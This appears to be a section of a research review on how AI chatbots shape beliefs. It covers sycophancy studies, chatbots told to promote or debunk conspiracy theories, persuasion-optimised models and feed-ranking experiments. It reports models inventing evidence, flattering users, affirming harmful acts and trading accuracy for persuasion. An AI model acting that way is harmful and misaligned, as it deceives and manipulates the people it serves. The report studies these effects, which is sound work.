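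In most of the experiments, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. The table shows the average change in belief from before to after the conversation.

| Model | Instructed to argue for | Instructed to argue against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
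| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Without the accuracy rule, GPT-4o changed people's beliefs about as much when it argued for the theory as when it argued against it, and OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made no significant difference. But very large changes were more common when it argued against the theory. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people moved at least 40 points in that case, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory.

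Dialogue is therefore a strong means of changing beliefs, and the direction depends mainly on the model's instructions, but also on whether it follows them. When the researchers told GPT-5.2, one of the newer models they tested, to argue for the theory, it usually argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds but hardly changed its ability to debunk them. One reason is that it failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was meant to, and often argued against it instead. Even when it did argue for the theory, it was less persuasive.

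Accuracy did not remove the problem entirely, because a model can mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. Across the three GPT-4o experiments, even the most accurate quarter of the conversations in which the model promoted a belief raised that belief by 5 to 12 points. The clean fact-check in the original debunking experiment is good evidence that the individual claims were true, but true claims can also support a false conclusion.

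Afterwards, the researchers told everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory that the AI might have used false information. A new conversation then rebutted the false claims. In the experiment with the safeguards removed, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant's belief that the government controls behavior with chemicals sprayed from aircraft began at 49, rose to 99 after the first conversation and fell to 10 after the correction.

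Participants received these corrections immediately, along with an admission that the AI might have misled them. Someone who hears a chatbot argue for something false at home may never receive a correction or an admission. The experiments also did not measure how long the new beliefs would have lasted without a correction, or whether a chatbot could further harden the views of people who were already convinced.

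The researchers found a clearer advantage for the truth when they asked people to write a social media post about the theory. After the newer models argued against it, the share of people who would probably post in its favor fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. Arguing for the theory changed what people would post much less, even with models that changed private beliefs as much when arguing for it as against it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about repeating a doubtful claim in public because it could damage their reputation. Since these posts were imaginary, we don't know how far that caution would extend to real ones.

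People also tended to prefer the chatbot that misled them. In both experiments where GPT-4o was free to invent evidence, participants rated its arguments as stronger, more informative and more collaborative when it promoted the theory than when it argued against it. The researchers suggest that because participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, arguments for a theory affirmed their judgment and arguments against it challenged that judgment.

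## When does an agreeable chatbot make people surer?

An agreeable chatbot usually makes people surer, but it makes them more extreme mainly when it leaves out the other side's arguments. Three teams have tested such chatbots, and their results seem to conflict. In political discussions, chatbots told to validate people made people's views more extreme. In personal quarrels, people whose chatbot took their side felt more justified than those whose chatbot criticized them. But in decisions about money, risk and fairness, a flattering chatbot still moved people's choices away from their initial leanings.

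### Why do models learn to agree?

Sycophancy comes partly from training chatbots on people's preferences. Commonly, developers train a second model to predict which replies people will prefer, then adjust the chatbot to produce replies that the second model scores highly. If people even slightly prefer agreeable replies, the chatbot can learn to agree. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) attributes chatbots' tendency to reinforce users' existing beliefs to such training and to efforts to maximize engagement.

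Testing before release can miss sycophancy, because users may like a flattering model. Before the sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. But according to OpenAI's account, automated tests looked good and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Simon Willison, a software developer who quotes that account, thinks the company's biggest mistake was to trust those results over the testers' judgment.

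### Arguing about politics

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with a total of 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, then gave both ratings again. The researchers assigned them to one of four versions of the chatbot:

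- a sycophantic one, instructed to validate and affirm their perspective
- a disagreeable one, instructed to question their beliefs and open them up to other perspectives
- an ordinary one, with no special instructions
- a control, which talked to them about owning dogs and cats

The second experiment repeated this with GPT-5 and 1,019 people, who discussed abortion, immigration or universal healthcare.

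Iyer (2025) quotes the main figures in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*. The sycophantic chatbot raised attitude extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. The disagreeable chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. The ordinary chatbot did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had predicted it would.

Accounts of the study differ slightly on whether disagreement moderates people. According to the abstract, disagreeable chatbots reduced both extremity and certainty, which fits the 2.28-point fall. In a later summary in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) write more cautiously that explicitly sycophantic or "anti-sycophantic" models "sometimes" shifted attitudes. Both can be right, since an effect may appear overall without appearing in every experiment. The figures come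 from the September 2025 preprint, which was still the current version when Hedrih wrote about it in January 2026.

A sycophantic chatbot can offer praise, supporting evidence or both. To separate their effects, Rathje and colleagues ran a third experiment with 1,183 people and three models (GPT-5, Claude and Gemini). Some of the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots gave facts, while others only validated or disagreed. When the chatbots gave facts, people ended up more extreme after talking to the sycophantic version than after talking to the disagreeable one. Iyer reports no such difference when the chatbots gave no facts. One-sided facts seem to have made people more extreme, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable.

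This matches the debunking experiments, in which facts and evidence also accounted for most of the effect. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) found a similar pattern when it varied both the slant and the tone of AI answers about ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters rank the candidates. Slanted information had a strong effect on people's attitudes, and a sycophantic tone had a smaller but still significant effect.

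In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, though both had instructions to take a side. This could make one-sided facts more persuasive, since people are less likely to discount a source they consider neutral. Talking to sycophantic chatbots also made people more likely to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

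### Taking sides in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues studied a more personal kind of belief, whether someone is in the right. They found that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The paper's figures suggest that this means 49 percentage points, a much larger gap than the one implied by Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, which describes models as "49 percent more likely than a human" to affirm a person's view. If people affirm 39% of requests for advice, "49 percent more likely" would put the models at about 58%.

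| Queries | People affirmed | Models affirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for advice | 39% | about 87% (48 points more) |
| 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts | Not given | 47% |

The average of 48, 51 and 47 is 49. A relative increase would also make no sense for the Reddit posts, because their baseline is zero. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the community had voted in the wrong, and the models sided with about half of these people anyway.

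The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas adapted from the Reddit posts and read a single reply that either affirmed or disapproved of their actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or nonsycophantic chatbot for eight turns. Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing.

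| Experiment | Participants | Effect on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labeled AI or human | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own conflicts. They probably knew much more about these than about an imagined dilemma, so the reply was a smaller share of the information they had. Even so, a one-point gap on a seven-point scale is large for a single conversation. Participants also apologized or admitted fault in 75% of their letters to the other person after nonsycophantic replies, compared with 50% after sycophantic ones.

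Neither the tone of the reply nor the label changed these judgments significantly. People who saw the adviser as more objective were more affected by sycophancy, and participants often described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. This omission resembles the one-sided facts in the political experiments.

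Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments had no neutral baseline, partly because people often took "neutral" replies as approval. The experiments therefore can't show how much of the difference between the groups came from flattery and how much from criticism. In the live chat, the average rating for being in the right was about 5.2 with the sycophantic chatbot and 4.2 with the one that disapproved. If people who had talked to no chatbot would have given themselves 4.7, flattery raised the rating by half a point and criticism lowered it by the same amount. If they would have given themselves 5.2, flattery had no effect and criticism caused the whole difference.

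### Thirty decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann included people who had no conversation. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 American adults, each of whom faced ten decisions from a set of 30. The decisions included choosing how much of $3 to give to a stranger, splitting $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, estimating a tax bill, and rating a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. Most of the decisions affected how much participants or other people were paid.

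Each decision followed the same steps:

1. Participants read the problem, answered two questions to show they understood it, and said which way they were leaning.
2. The researchers randomly assigned them to no chat, an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.
3. Those with a chatbot sent an opening message that stated their leaning, then talked for up to four minutes.
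4. Everyone made a final choice and rated how certain they were that it was the best one.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 decisions. The more sycophantic version had one extra instruction, to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning and the reasons they provide", which increased the share of supporting arguments to 77%.

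For each decision, the researchers measured polarization as the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned up (for example, towards giving more) and people who had leaned down. A chatbot's effect is therefore

change in polarization = (effect on people leaning up) − (effect on people leaning down)

The ordinary chatbot lowered the choices of people leaning up by 0.113 SD and raised those of people leaning down by 0.103 SD, so polarization changed by

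−0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216 SD

Without a chatbot, the gap between the two groups was 1.03 SD, so the conversations narrowed it by about a fifth. Most people presumably still chose the way they had been leaning, but less strongly.

The more sycophantic chatbot changed polarization by −0.03 SD, which was not statistically significant. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.10 to 0.04 SD, so even this version is unlikely to have made choices much more polarized on average.

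These results surprised researchers. Before seeing them, 249 experts in fields such as economics, psychology and computer science predicted the effect of the ordinary chatbot. About 85% correctly expected it to be sycophantic, but 82% expected a sycophantic chatbot to increase polarization. Predictions were similar across fields and levels of seniority.

Some of the apparent moderation may be confusion, because a random change is more likely to move someone near the top of a scale down than up. Conlon and Schwardmann found some sign of this in the three decisions with only two options. When they replaced those choices with people's certainty about which option was best, the overall effect shrank from about 0.21 to 0.13 SD. But confusion should also make answers less accurate, and on questions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 SD.

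It also made people surer, by 0.14 SD on questions with a correct answer and by 0.12 SD on the rest. They grew more confident in their final choice, which was on average more moderate than their initial leaning, but no surer that the initial leaning was right. Measuring only certainty would have missed the moderation.

In the Global Dialogues survey, 44.5% of users said that AI had made them more certain about their important beliefs. An ordinary chatbot can lead people to give such answers while also making them more accurate and less extreme. Flattery may still contribute to this certainty, since the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty more than the ordinary one did. It also reduced errors less, though the difference in errors was not always significant.

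### How can a flattering reply moderate someone?

Suppose a woman is deciding how strongly to support a new tax, on a scale from 0 to 100. She starts from 50, adds 5 points for each argument in favor that she knows and subtracts 5 for each argument against. She has thought of four arguments in favor and none against, so she is at

50 + (4 × 5) = 70

A chatbot tells her that her reasoning is excellent. It repeats her four arguments, then mentions two drawbacks. Two-thirds of its arguments support her, slightly more than the 62% in the experiment. But the supporting arguments are old to her and the drawbacks are new, so she moves to

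50 + (4 × 5) − (2 × 5) = 60

Whether an agreeable chatbot makes a person surer depends on how many of its arguments on each side are new to them, not on how many it gives. The table shows other possibilities.

| Arguments in favor she already knew | Arguments in the reply | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 4 for, 2 against | 70 | 60 |
| Two of the four | 4 for, 2 against | 60 | 60 |
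| One of the four | 4 for, 2 against | 55 | 60 |
| All four | 4 for, 0 against | 70 | 70 |
| Two of the four | 4 for, 0 against | 60 | 70 |

The same balanced-looking flattery makes her view more moderate in the first row, leaves it unchanged in the second and makes it more extreme in the third. If the reply mentions no drawbacks, it can only leave her view unchanged or make it more extreme. Even when her position stays at 70, hearing all her arguments repeated might well make her surer of it.

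In one published conversation that follows a similar course, a participant was leaning towards contributing little to a shared fund, in which every dollar contributed would grow to $1.20 and be split equally among three people. The ordinary chatbot sympathized and explained that contributing would cost the participant money whatever the others did. But it also pointed out that everyone would end up with less if they all held back, and suggested contributing 40–50% as a compromise. The participant contributed $1.61 out of $3. Another participant with the same leaning talked to the more sycophantic chatbot, which praised their instincts and offered no reason to contribute, and they gave nothing. Two conversations are weak evidence, since these people might have chosen the same amounts anyway, but the first shows how a chatbot can agree with someone and still give them a reason to reconsider.

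The evidence across all 30 decisions fits this explanation. Where chatbots gave a larger share of supporting arguments, they moderated people less. That share predicted the effect on choices better than agreement did, and flattery was the weakest predictor. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that people may discount praise, as buyers discount advertisements, or that a little validation may make them more willing to listen to the other side. They did not record which arguments each person had already considered, so they can't tell how much each explanation contributes.

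### Why the results differ

| | Political issues | Personal conflicts (live chat) | Thirty decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Rathje and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
| Agreeable chatbot | Instructed to validate | Set up to affirm the user | Ordinary, or instructed to be more sycophantic |
| Compared with | A chat about pets | A chatbot that disapproved | No chat |
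| Outcome | Attitudes and certainty | Feeling in the right | Choices and certainty |
| Effect of the agreeable chatbot | More extreme and more certain | More convinced of being in the right | Less extreme (ordinary) or unchanged (more sycophantic), and more certain |

The comparison groups explain a good deal. If Conlon and Schwardmann had compared only their two chatbots, they would have found that the more sycophantic one increased polarization by

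−0.033 − (−0.216) = 0.183 SD

and might have concluded that sycophancy drives people apart. It did so relative to a less sycophantic chatbot, but not relative to making the decision alone. Similarly, the sycophantic chatbot in the political experiments raised extremity by 2.68 points compared with a chat about pets. Compared with the disagreeable chatbot, the figure would be 2.68 + 2.28 = 4.96 points, nearly twice as large. The effects on people in personal conflicts come from a comparison of this second kind, so they probably overstate what flattery does on its own.

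Instructions matter too. Without special instructions, the chatbot in the study of political issues did not significantly increase extremity, and the one in the study of 30 decisions moderated people's choices. Cheng and colleagues deliberately made the chatbot in the personal conflicts sycophantic, but it affirmed people about as often as leading commercial systems do. We therefore can't dismiss their results as the product of an unrealistically flattering chatbot.

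The two chatbots that researchers instructed to be sycophantic still had different effects. One made political views more extreme, while the other left choices about where they would have been without a chat. About 23% of the second chatbot's arguments were opposing ones, which may have offset the rest. The subject matter could also matter. Few people have thought about how many tables of digits they would count for 25 cents each, so a chatbot can easily mention something they have overlooked. Many people already know the main arguments for and against gun control, but a chatbot told to validate their views can still give them new facts for their own side. This explanation is an inference, since neither study tested the same chatbot on both kinds of question.

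In a personal conflict, the chatbot gets only one person's account, whereas the 30 decisions themselves contain reasons for both options. Moral content alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the ordinary chatbot moderated choices about as much in moral decisions, such as how much money to give away, as in others. But nobody in those experiments had to admit having treated a friend badly. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects where people's identity or self-image is at stake.

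### Do people want more flattery?

Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently chose sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality than critical ones and, in the live chat, were 13% more willing to use the sycophantic model again. Cheng and colleagues warn that this gives developers little reason to reduce sycophancy.

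But participants in the 30 decisions liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less than the ordinary one. They rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this last difference was marginally significant. The ordinary chatbot already agreed with people most of the time. People may dislike contradiction and enjoy some validation without wanting more than they already get.

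Competition between companies may keep chatbots agreeable without making them steadily more so. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their study to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more supporting arguments than opposing ones, but this imbalance showed no significant upward trend among models released since 2024. The ordinary chatbot also moderated the views of people who used AI at least weekly more than those of people who used AI less often. This counts against the idea that heavy users are especially easy to polarize, though frequent users may differ from others in many ways.

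People may also want different things in an experiment than they do at home. The participants' decisions often had money at stake, so they had a reason to value useful advice over comfort. Someone who opens a chatbot after an argument with a partner may want comfort more. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes an ongoing experiment that varies the level of sycophancy and examines whether different users need different amounts.

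Most of this evidence comes from conversations lasting a few minutes, so it can't show the effects of weeks of agreement or of a long spiral. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, reports five studies, including a three-week experiment. They found that sycophantic AI gave people immediate emotional support and changed how they approached their closest relationships. If people turn to friends less often as a result, they may hear less from some of the people most likely to tell them they are wrong.

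## Which design features loosen or harden beliefs?

The facts and evidence in a chatbot's reply change beliefs more reliably than any other part of it. The reply's tone affects how people feel about those who disagree with them more than it affects what they believe. In a feed, the rule that selects the posts can loosen or harden beliefs.

Most chatbot features affect how much a person's belief changes. Whether the chatbot argues for or against that belief determines if it hardens or loosens. A detailed case for a new tax, for example, should weaken an opponent's view and strengthen a supporter's.

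### Removing the evidence

*Just the Facts* tested why debunking dialogues work by assigning 1,297 people to eight versions of a dialogue with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory. The table shows the main changes to the dialogue.

| Change to the dialogue | Did it still reduce belief? |
|---|---|
| Participants knew that the AI aimed to change their minds | Yes |
| Participants had to debate the AI | Yes |
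| The AI offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade | Yes |
| The AI kept its explanations short | Yes |
| The AI tried to persuade without presenting any counterevidence | No |

Each version had about 160 people on average, so the experiment could have missed small differences between the versions that worked. The last row is more informative, because a chatbot that tried to persuade people without counterevidence had no detectable effect.

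The researchers also classified the AI's persuasive tactics, and only those based on reasoning significantly accounted for the change in belief. Participants who felt persuaded mostly credited the evidence. Self-reports like these are weak support, but they agree with the randomized comparison. The dialogues also worked better on people who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence against one's own views.

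### More facts, more persuasion

A much larger study extends this result from conspiracy theories to politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models, which argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues. The figures below come from the July preprint, and *Science* published the study later that year. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

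The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight strategies. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, 27% more. Some strategies from research on human persuasion did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. These included moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions and personal stories.

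Strategies that produced more checkable claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. This is a correlation across strategies, which may also differ in other ways. But it fits the result of removing the evidence from debunking dialogues, and the finding that one-sided facts did more than validation to make people's political views more extreme.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI could overtake even elite human persuaders because it can produce large amounts of information quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) supports this prediction. The people the AI competed against included elite debaters, four of them world champions.

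### Training a model to persuade

Developers can also train a model to be more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would change a person's view the most. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The method resembles the training that can make chatbots sycophantic, except that it favors replies that change people's minds over replies that please them.

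Selecting replies this way made openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. It raised the effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate successful conversations added only 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Selecting replies added about 0.6 points for commercial models, which had already been extensively trained.

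Size mattered too. The researchers estimate that

gain in persuasion ≈ 1.59 × log₁₀(increase in computing power used for training)

so a model trained with 100 times as much computing power would be about 3.2 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers treat as equal in size, differed by 3.5 points. The later version, from March 2025, was the more persuasive. A company could therefore change how strongly its chatbot influences people through an update that users barely notice.

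Personalization, which meant giving the model extra information about the person such as their initial attitude, age or party, added only 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point. Every chatbot in the study could already respond to what people wrote during the conversation, and the extra information may add little once someone has started to explain their view. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that debunking works because the chatbot answers each person's own reasons.

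### The cost in accuracy

The most persuasive models and instructions tended to be less accurate. An automated check, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims across the study as more accurate than not. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o concentrated on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims met that standard, compared with 78% when it used other strategies. Choosing replies for their persuasiveness also reduced accuracy by about 2 percentage points in the openly available models.

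The researchers then estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points. In such conversations, the AI made an average of 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition.

False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. One model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make up information, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. However, a rule requiring accuracy made GPT-4o much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. The two results are compatible because policy questions usually have true arguments on both sides, while few true facts support a false conspiracy theory.

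All these figures measure persuasion towards an assigned position. In the average condition, people who had disagreed with the position moved 15.2 points towards it, compared with an average of 9.4 for everyone. The conversations loosened opponents' views considerably, but any movement towards the position among people who already agreed made their views more extreme.

### Conversation or a written message?

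Conversation itself seems to make chatbots more persuasive. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a conversation than in a 200-word message it had written, a difference of 2.9 points. GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive in conversation, a difference of 3.6 points. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (2025) reports a different result in experiments on the war in Ukraine and immigration. A chatbot, human persuaders with a financial incentive and a written text each reduced polarization by roughly 10 percentage points, with no significant difference between them, though people enjoyed the AI conversations more. The two studies may not conflict, because a three-point advantage is easy to miss without a very large sample.

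A post in a feed is more like the written message than the conversation, so a chatbot that argues a case may change more minds than one post making the same case. But a feed can show someone dozens of posts a day. The British participants also earned money for their time, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political arguments with a chatbot.

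### Detail and a confident tone

Chatbots answer most everyday questions with a single response rather than a sustained argument. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* reports an experiment in which 304 Americans rated factual claims and opinions, read an AI response to each, then rated them again. The responses varied in detail and tone. Detailed ones contained at least two sources, two facts and two statistics, and the tone was hedged ("might", "I'm not sure"), neutral or very confident ("undoubtedly").

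| Feature of the response | Extra movement towards the AI's position, out of 100 | Odds of switching sides |
|---|---|---|
| More detail | 3.7 points | About 2.4 times as high |
| Neutral instead of hedged tone | 5.8 points | About 2.1 times as high |
| Very confident instead of hedged tone | 3.4 points | No significant change |

The odds come from the coefficients in the study's statistical model. For detail, the coefficient is 0.87, and *e*^0.87 ≈ 2.4.

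A neutral tone was the most persuasive, perhaps because hedging makes an answer seem unreliable and great confidence makes it seem pushy. People moved away from the AI's position in about 23% of trials with hedged responses, compared with about 18% with neutral or very confident ones. Some of this movement happened because people misread which side the AI was on.

The same responses loosened some beliefs and hardened others. In 28.7% of trials, the AI agreed with the person, who then became surer. In 21.0%, the person switched to the AI's side, and in 9.0% they kept their own view but held it less strongly. Hardening was common partly because the AI often agreed with people's initial views. In the factual task, the AI was always right, and participants were already right in 63% of trials before they saw its answer, so much of the hardening there was justified.

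### Blunt or receptive?

A chatbot that disagrees politely is no better at moderating someone's position than a blunt one, but it leaves them feeling warmer towards people on the other side. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this in two experiments with 1,035 Americans. Participants rated their positions on gun regulation, energy, the budget deficit and the war in Ukraine. GPT-4o-mini then argued against whichever view was most extreme, in one of three ways:

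- bluntly, without acknowledging the participant's view
- receptively, by hedging its claims and acknowledging the participant's view
- receptively and with active listening, which mainly meant ending each message with a question

A control group chatted with the AI about firefighters. Only the first experiment included the version that was receptive but asked no questions.

Across the two experiments, the blunt chatbot reduced extremity by 0.28 SD compared with the control group, and the receptive one reduced it by 0.27 SD. Each effect is about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 (the midpoint) to 5 (either end). Average extremity across all groups fell by about 0.6 points, so the control group must have become less extreme too, as often happens when people who gave an extreme rating are asked to rate again.

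Tone had a clearer effect on warmth. People who had talked to the receptive, listening chatbot felt 0.55 SD warmer towards those who disagreed with them than people who had talked to the blunt one, and 0.23 SD warmer than the control group, who had chatted about firefighters. The blunt chatbot therefore seems to have made people colder than the control chat did. However, this difference did not appear on a second measure, in which people rated their opponents on traits such as selfishness and intelligence. There, the receptive chatbot's group gave ratings 0.31 SD more favourable than those of both other groups.

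People were also much more willing to talk again to the receptive chatbot than to the blunt one, by 1.35 SD, and somewhat more willing to talk to a person who disagreed with them. So a chatbot can disagree with people without making them unwilling to talk to it again. The conversations also increased intellectual humility, or recognizing that one's own view might be wrong. The researchers measured all of this straight after the conversation, so the effects may not have lasted.

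### Whose side does the chatbot seem to be on?

People usually expect members of their own party to agree with them and members of the other party to disagree. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) varied party and opinion separately. They had GPT-4.1 speak as a Democrat or a Republican who either agreed or disagreed with the participant. The 1,983 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, each chose an issue and exchanged up to four messages with the chatbot.

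The table compares three versions of the chatbot with one that shared the participant's party and opinion. The last two columns use five-point scales.

| Chatbot | Affective polarization | Satisfaction | Willingness to discuss politics with that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 points | −0.80 | −0.23 |
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 points | −0.28 | −0.63 |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.0 points | −0.71 | −0.82 |

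The result in the last row is less reliable than the others. It disappeared when the researchers looked only at people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position, and they suspect some of it came from the chatbot's politeness.

Of the other two versions, the opponent who agreed made people warmer towards the other party, while the ally who disagreed mainly made them cooler towards their own. The latter reduces affective polarization without improving anyone's opinion of their opponents. Both versions also made people think the parties were closer together on the issue, by 9.6 points with the opponent and 4.6 with the ally.

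No version had a detectable effect on how extreme people's own positions were, compared with the agreeing ally. This differs from the earlier finding that sycophantic chatbots left people with more extreme views than disagreeable ones did, perhaps because the sycophantic chatbots were instructed to validate the user, while these were instructed to play a member of a party.

About a month later, 1,627 of the participants answered the questions again. The only remaining effect was that people whose ally had disagreed with them saw their own party as further from their position. Most effects of a single surprising conversation seem to fade quickly, and the lower satisfaction scores suggest that many people would not choose to have a second one.

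People don't always dislike opposing material. Dolan (2026), in *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust*, describes two small studies of a chatbot that offered four mainstream headlines about climate change and four that opposed climate action or called climate change a hoax. People with strong conspiracy beliefs trusted the chatbot more than others did and were keener to use it again. But in the larger study, they spent less time reading the mainstream summaries than the alternative ones. Neither study measured changes in belief. Because scientists overwhelmingly agree about climate change, presenting the two sides as equals could also make a false belief seem more respectable.

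### Arguing for the other side

Teachers sometimes ask students to argue for a view they reject, and earlier classroom studies found this can reduce polarization. The exercise worked less well with a chatbot. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, asked 527 Americans to argue either for or against their own view. Most argued with GPT-5.1, which took the opposite side, while 58 wrote an essay alone.

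People who defended their own view moved 0.20 SD further towards the other side than those who argued against their own view. The gap between their opinions of people who agreed and disagreed with them also narrowed by 0.21 SD more. This is probably because the chatbot argued the opposite side, so people who defended their view got the case against it, while those who played devil's advocate got a fluent case for what they already believed.

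Devil's advocates who argued with the chatbot also reported 0.53 SD less understanding of the other side's perspective than those who wrote an essay. Two weeks later, their general tendency to take other people's perspectives had risen slightly. The researchers suggest that people may remember their own arguments longer than arguments the AI gave them. This idea needs another test because the analysis was unplanned and had only ten essay writers for comparison.

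The chatbot also held either a debate, which it tried to win, or a discussion, in which it looked for common ground. The format made no significant difference when people defended their own view. When people were told to argue against their own view, a discussion reduced hostility by 0.26 SD more than a debate did. The comparisons are rough, because about 17% of the people told to do this didn't.

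Among those who defended their own view, opinions on three other issues did not change, and their feelings about opponents had rebounded by the second session two weeks later.

### How should a feed choose posts?

The most important design choice in a feed may be whose approval determines what people see. Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, isolated this choice in a small artificial feed. First, 497 Americans voted on 72 short posts about six topics, including religion, content moderation and whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. They upvoted 57% of the posts that fitted their existing belief and 24% of those that did not. Posts with more toxic language attracted more votes overall.

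The researchers then recruited 1,000 other people, who rated their beliefs before and after seeing three posts on each topic. One of five rules determined which posts they saw.

| Rule | Posts shown |
|---|---|
| Random | Any three |
| Engagement | Those with the most votes, up or down |
| Personalized engagement | Those with the most upvotes from the reader's own political side |
| Bridging | Those with the most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes |
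| Intelligence | Those that the other side upvoted and the reader's own side tended to skip |

For questions of value, the researchers measured the change in variance, a standard measure of how spread out beliefs are:

change = variance after − variance before

If two people's beliefs move from 30 and 70 to 20 and 80, the variance rises from 400 to 900, so their beliefs have polarized. But variance falls when people converge, even on an extreme view, so a rule that promotes consensus doesn't necessarily loosen beliefs.

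Personalized engagement, the rule closest to what large platforms use, led to more polarized and less accurate beliefs than any other rule. Yet the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* reports that people rated those feeds as more insightful. As with sycophantic chatbots, people liked material that supported their side and did not notice its harmful effect on their beliefs.

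Bridging increased consensus on some topics, and the intelligence rule made some forecasts more accurate. Neither rule was best in every situation, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026). In it, co-author Philipp Lorenz-Spreen warns that a better algorithm has little value if users leave the platform.

The artificial feed contained only arguments about the topic, unlike a typical Facebook feed, and people rated their beliefs immediately after reading them. That could explain why this experiment found differences between sorting rules, while the large Facebook experiments found little effect on political attitudes.

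Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, using a browser extension to change people's feeds on three platforms for six months around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned 9,386 users to one of five alternative rankings or a control group. On average, the alternatives reduced affective polarization and, according to the paper's subtitle, did so "without Sacrificing Engagement". This result and the experiment that moved hostile posts on X suggest that ranking can change how people feel about opponents even where it does little to change their own positions.

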